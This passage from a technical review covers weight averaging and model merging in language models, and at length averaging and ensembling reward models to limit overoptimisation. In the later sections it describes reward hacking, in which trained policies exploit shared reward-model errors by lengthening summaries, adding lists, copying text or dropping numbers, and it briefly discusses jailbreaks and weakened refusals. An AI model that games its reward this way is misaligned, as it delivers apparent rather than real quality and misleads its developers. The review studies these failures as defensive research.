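#### Results on language models

For the main language experiment, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B three times on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. GSM8K (school maths problems) and SciQ (science questions) resemble the training data, while the other three tests are meant to be harder. The table gives mean results over the three runs. Model Stock combines two fine-tuned models, so its results are means over the three possible pairs.

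| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned | MonoSoup | Model Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.6 | 55.9 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| SciQ | 92.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| GSM-Plus | 22.5 | 30.3 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 50.1 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 33.7 | 35.4 | 36.7 | 36.6 |

The paper highlights gains of 9.2 points on GSM-Plus and GSM8K-Platinum, but these are relative to the starting model. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the two scores by 7.8 and 7.0 points on average. MonoSoup itself added about one point on every test, with little difference between the familiar and harder ones. Fine-tuning had improved all five scores, so there was no lost ability to recover.

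A second experiment is a better test of forgetting. It uses a Qwen3-0.6B model that someone else had fine-tuned only on English mathematics.

| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned | MonoSoup |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, English | 45.2 | 40.4 | 47.6 |
| MGSM, mean of seven other languages | 30.7 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| GSM8K | 42.1 | 44.8 | 48.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.5 | 32.9 | 33.1 |
| HellaSwag | 37.4 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
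| MMLU, humanities | 36.7 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 47.6 | 52.5 | 55.4 |

Only the MGSM scores fell after fine-tuning, and MonoSoup brought them back to slightly above the starting level. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues interpret this as MonoSoup restoring and refining the model's command of other languages. But the English score fell and recovered more than the scores in other languages. MGSM's English problems come from GSM8K, where fine-tuning had raised the score. The researchers prompted the model differently for the two tests, so part of the drop on MGSM may have come from the model getting worse at following that test's worked examples.

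The 1.1-point lead over the starting model in the other languages is too small to establish added robustness. MGSM has 250 problems per language, which gives each score a standard error of about three points. A single run can only produce scores that are multiples of 0.4%, but five of the eight MonoSoup scores are not. Those scores may be averages over several runs, which would make them hard to compare with the other columns.

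On GSM8K and MMLU, MonoSoup beat both the starting model and the fine-tuned model by at least two points. The weight changes from fine-tuning evidently helped on these tests, and a reduced version of them helped more. Plain interpolation might have done as well, but the researchers did not include it in any of the language tests.

MonoSoup also improved a low-rank adapter merged into the same base model, by 0.7 points on GSM8K and by 0.8 to 2.8 points on four MGSM languages. The adapter had a rank of 8, so MonoSoup had at most eight directions to reweight in each matrix. MonoSoup took only 83 seconds to process a 14-billion-parameter model, but the paper gives no accuracy results at that size.

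### Early and late checkpoints of a reasoning model

Tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, even on the task it is learning. This matters when developers sample several solutions to a problem and choose among them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k solutions is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1−p)ᵏ.

Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves the first and solves the second 10% of the time. With one attempt per problem, model B has the higher average success rate, at 55% against 50%. With four attempts per problem, where one success is enough, model A reaches 94% and model B only 67%, because B usually fails all four attempts at the second problem.

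*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* found that when Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B were fine-tuned on mathematics for ten epochs, Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. The paper's remedy was to average the weights of the latest checkpoint equally with those of the checkpoint saved after the first epoch.

The averaged model did better than the latest checkpoint on both Pass@1 and Pass@k. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, averaging improved Gemma's results by 5% to 7% when a majority vote or a reward model chose among many solutions. Sampling more randomly from the latest checkpoint also made solutions more varied, but it lowered Pass@1.

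The paper explains this with an upper limit on the average Pass@k over a test set:

mean Pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)ᵏᐟ²,

where m is the mean error rate on a single attempt and v is the variance of p across problems. This is not the variance between training runs that appeared in the image studies. A large v means that the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others. Fine-tuning lowered m but raised v, more random sampling did the reverse, and averaging lowered both.

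The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher Pass@1 with less data than either the early or the late checkpoint. In a simplified setting with several equally good strategies, the paper proves that reinforcement learning eventually settles on one of them. A penalty for moving away from the initial model prevents this but keeps the strategies in their original proportions, so neither version of reinforcement learning restores variety lost in fine-tuning.

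Most of these tests used the same kind of problem as the training data. To test the method under distribution shift, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenThoughts-114k, a mixture of mathematics, science and coding, and evaluated it on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Averaging the final checkpoint with the one from the third epoch again improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence of a gain under shift. The paper leaves open whether the method has other limitations in larger models.

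### Merging in released models

Developers also use merging to build the models they release, usually to combine several specialists. Hitit and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cohere, the developer of Command A, which found that merged models kept much of each specialist's performance in its own domain but did not surpass it. They also cite Awasthy and colleagues (2025), who merged models trained for different objectives into a "teacher" and used its outputs to train another model. Both examples show that merging is a practical way to combine skills, but neither is evidence that it improves performance on unfamiliar text.

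### Effects on refusals

There is little direct evidence on whether averaging preserves a model's refusals of harmful requests. Lin and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together and report a single reward, which could stay high even if the model refused less often. Hitit and colleagues merged some public models whose makers had suppressed refusals, but none of their 16 benchmarks measures refusals. They do cite three earlier papers as evidence that weight averaging makes models more robust to adversarial attacks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

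The effect of averaging on refusals probably depends on which model refuses more reliably. If preference tuning taught the model to refuse, mixing in the earlier weights could undo part of that training. If a later fine-tune for mathematics weakened a chat model's refusals, mixing the chat model back in could restore them. The restored refusals would still fail on any jailbreak that worked on the chat model, unless averaging itself added robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues warn that MonoSoup's gains under natural shifts don't guarantee robustness to adversarial inputs.

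## Averaging and ensembling reward models

The RLHF experiments in the previous section averaged the policy, the language model that writes the answers. Researchers can also average or ensemble the reward models that score those answers.

### How optimisation finds a reward model's errors

To build a reward model, researchers usually take a fine-tuned language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. They train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one. Training minimises

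−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, and the logistic function σ turns the difference in score into a probability. A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that y⁺ wins.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the policy's weights to raise its expected score, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Researchers measure this movement as KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability. Best-of-N reaches a KL divergence of at most log N − (N−1)/N, or 5.9 for N = 1,000, while reinforcement learning can reach several hundred.

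Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. On average, the highest-scoring of 64 answers is 1.65 better than a typical answer, and its score overstates this improvement by 1.65. If the scores of five reward models with independent errors are averaged, the chosen answer is 2.14 better and the overstatement falls to 0.43. If the five models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chosen answer is 1.73 better and the overstatement is 1.45, which is hardly better than with one model. As with the covariance term in the image studies, averaging helps only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

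Reinforcement learning is riskier than this example because the policy also drifts away from the preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges to measure the effect of optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result as a gold score that rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation, and they call the exploitation of a reward model's errors reward hacking.

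### Weight-averaged reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, applied the model soup recipe to reward models that judge summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned ten copies of PaLM-XXS, a small Google model, on preferences supplied by the much larger PaLM-L instead of by people. The runs differed in three ways:

- the order of the training pairs;
- the learning rate (10⁻⁵, 4×10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴) and the dropout rate (0.05 or 0.1);
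- the starting weights, which came from step 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 of one earlier fine-tuning run on summaries.

As in DiWA, all ten runs started with the same output layer, which the researchers had trained first.

GPT-3 variants wrote the summaries in the training pairs. To test the reward models under distribution shift, Ramé and colleagues collected 92,000 pairs of summaries written by PaLM-XS models at different stages of training. Single reward models were about 76% accurate on this set, and combining two added less than a percentage point. Weight averages were slightly more accurate than ensembles. Combining two checkpoints from the same run was less accurate than combining models from two separate runs.

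The researchers ranked the ten models by accuracy on the shifted set and averaged the best two, six or all ten. This ranking requires preference labels for shifted data. The policy in their later reinforcement learning experiments was also a PaLM-XS model, so the summaries used for ranking were similar to those the reward models would later score.

### Label corruption and memorisation

Preference labels are noisy because people often disagree about which answer is better. To study the effect of this noise, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels. The weight average of two models reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than their ensemble did. It was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on the correctly labelled training pairs, but more accurate on the shifted test set.

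They explain this by adapting the two-layer model that Lin, Tan and colleagues applied to image classifiers. If each of many runs learns a given feature with probability p, the feature's contribution is proportional to p in the ensemble and to p² in the weight average. A feature that 90% of runs learn counts nine times as much as one that 10% learn in the ensemble, but 81 times as much in the weight average. If each run memorises wrong labels through features that few other runs learn, weight averaging suppresses those features more than ensembling does.

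The measured effect is modest. In the main example, both the single and the combined models reproduced 45% to 49% of the swapped labels. A model that had memorised none of them would reproduce about 23%, since these models judge about 77% of ordinary validation pairs correctly. Most of the memorisation therefore remained after averaging. Ramé and colleagues also acknowledge that if every reward model relies on summary length, the averaged model probably will too.

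### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning with WARM

For best-of-N sampling, Ramé and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 1,000 summaries per post. The summaries chosen by weight-averaged reward models beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons judged by PaLM-L. An average of six models also did better than an average of two, an ensemble of two or either of the two best single models. Of those two single models, the one that was more accurate on the shifted test set chose worse summaries from a T5 policy, so accuracy alone was not enough to choose between them.

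In the reinforcement learning experiments, a separate, larger reward model scored the policy during training. The policy's score rose at first and later fell, but averaging more reward models to train it delayed the fall. Averaging six models produced the best policy. Averaging ten delayed the fall further but did not raise the peak score, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate.

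After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with six averaged reward models beat the starting policy in 99.8% of PaLM-L's comparisons. The same policy had a 79.4% win rate against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model, which is a more useful figure because every trained policy beat the starting one. PaLM-L also supplied the training labels, so any bias it has, such as towards longer summaries, would count as quality in these results.

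The comparison with ensembles is narrower because Ramé and colleagues tested ensembles of only two models, to limit computation. A weight average of two models produced clearly better policies than a two-model ensemble, although both had nearly the same accuracy on the shifted pairs. Small differences in accuracy may matter more when a policy is trained against the reward model and can exploit its errors, but the researchers do not report how much the results vary between repeated policy runs.

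### Penalising disagreement

An ensemble keeps its members' scores separate, so researchers can combine them in ways other than averaging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three rules for combining them. In the table, all five reward models give answer A a score of 2. Four give answer B a score of 1, and the fifth gives it 7.

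| Rule | Formula | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/k) Σ Rᵢ | 2 | 2.2 |
| Worst case | min Rᵢ | 2 | 1 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | mean − λ·variance | 2 | −0.68 |

The mean prefers B because one model overrates it. Under the other two rules, a policy gains nothing by fooling a single model.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the training data and judge the results. Their reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the five members of each ensemble differed only in random seed. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules for combining the members' scores beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels wrong. When some labels were wrong, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not.

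Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's final score. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough to get most of the benefit.

These results qualify the claim in *WARM* that ensembles do not improve robustness to noisy preferences. An ensemble may reproduce more of the wrong labels than a weight average and still choose much better answers than a single model. Ramé and colleagues tested only ensembles that average the rewards of two models, and Coste and colleagues found that averaging was the weakest way to combine rewards when labels were noisy.

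### Different fine-tuning seeds and different pre-training seeds

Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model share whatever it learned in pre-training. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pre-trained five copies of T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks, including Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, giving 25 reward models per size for each task.

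The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but they often gave the highest score to different answers. Two T5-XL models from the same pre-training run gave the highest score to the same summary out of 64 only 43% of the time, and two from different runs did so 26% of the time. A model scored its own top summary 2.88 on average, while other models from the same pre-training run scored that summary 2.63 and models from different runs scored it 2.35. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed therefore misses about half of the excess score that models from different pre-training runs reveal.

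The next table shows the effect on best-of-N selection from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue answers per prompt. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen output higher than one from the starting policy. The ensembles average five scores.

| Reward model | Summaries: single | Fine-tuning seeds | Pre-training seeds | Dialogue: single | Fine-tuning seeds | Pre-training seeds |
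|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base (220M parameters) | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| T5-large (770M) | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| T5-XL (3B) | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Varying the pre-training seed more than doubled the gain on summaries and increased it on dialogue. The pre-training ensemble also did better in reinforcement learning on summaries with T5-large reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, the evaluator's score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with the fine-tuning ensemble, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with the pre-training ensemble.

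Weight averaging cannot use the extra diversity of independently pre-trained models, because high loss barriers separate them. WARM is therefore limited to models that share the same pre-training, which tend to make the same mistakes. Neither study compares WARM with a pre-training ensemble.

### Errors that every member shares

Even the pre-training ensembles did not stop reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the policies' answers that all the members rewarded:

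- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, from 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied passages about twice as long from the posts.
- In a news summarisation task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers, which removed an easy way to be wrong.

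These errors resemble the shortcuts that BERT runs share on HANS. Far from the training data, all ensemble members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so they barely disagree and a penalty on disagreement has little effect. This may be why the mean usually did as well as more cautious rules in these experiments.

Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion partly because of how they measured success. They used their gold model's scores as the measure of quality, so a policy that exploited that model's biases would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences for two of their tasks and checked the policies with two evaluators. The evaluator fine-tuned on the same preferences detected less reward hacking than a general language model not trained on them.

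### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests that even ensemble members from different model families can share exploitable errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgment of four language models (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) as the reward. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and the policy's accuracy on school maths problems improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising. The judges were prompted language models rather than fine-tuned reward models, and one was the policy itself, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.

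*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different seeds or models does not guarantee that evaluators will make different errors on the answers that optimisation reaches. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for ensembling. If a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the starting policy's answers, improvements in its score carry over to the true reward. The average of several models can get that close only if their errors mostly cancel.

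Researchers usually test reward models on current benchmarks by scoring fixed answers, without training a policy. *BaseReward* (2025) combined reward models built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B and tested them on benchmarks including RewardBench and RM-Bench. Averaging their scores helped, and weighting the models by validation accuracy had no clear advantage over a simple average. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N performance well, while for good results in reinforcement learning it is necessary but not sufficient. A higher benchmark score from averaging is therefore weak evidence that a policy will find fewer errors to exploit.

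Other studies have reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which performed about as well in reinforcement learning as three separate models. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merged value models, which predict reward while a language model is still writing, and closely matched their ensemble with less computation. This result supports using weight averaging to approximate an ensemble, including any errors its members share.

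### Averaging compared with one larger reward model

For the same total number of weights, a larger reward model is usually at least as good as an ensemble of smaller ones that share their pre-training. Five T5-large models have 3.85 billion parameters in total, somewhat more than one T5-XL. With different fine-tuning seeds, the ensemble of five scored 81.4% on summaries and 77.6% on dialogue, compared with 85.3% and 77.9% for the single T5-XL. With different pre-training seeds, the ensemble nearly matched the T5-XL on summaries (85.0%) and beat it on dialogue (79.2%).

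Pre-training diversity helped more in reinforcement learning. On summaries, averaging the rewards from five separately pre-trained T5-large models gave a best evaluator score of 2.04, compared with 1.66 for averaging the T5-large fine-tuning ensemble and 1.73 for a single T5-XL. On dialogue, the pre-training ensemble and the single T5-XL scored about the same.

In *WARM*, averaging the weights of up to ten PaLM-XXS reward models did not match the accuracy of the larger PaLM-XS reward model on the shifted pairs. The averages stayed below about 77%, while PaLM-XS reached 80.1%. The smaller averaged model takes less compute to run, which matters because the reward model scores a very large number of answers during reinforcement learning.

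Developers can combine ensembling with a larger reward model. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when the reward model was almost as large as the policy. Ensembling raised T5-XL's result on summaries from 85.3% to 87.3% when the ensemble members had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% when they had different pre-training seeds.
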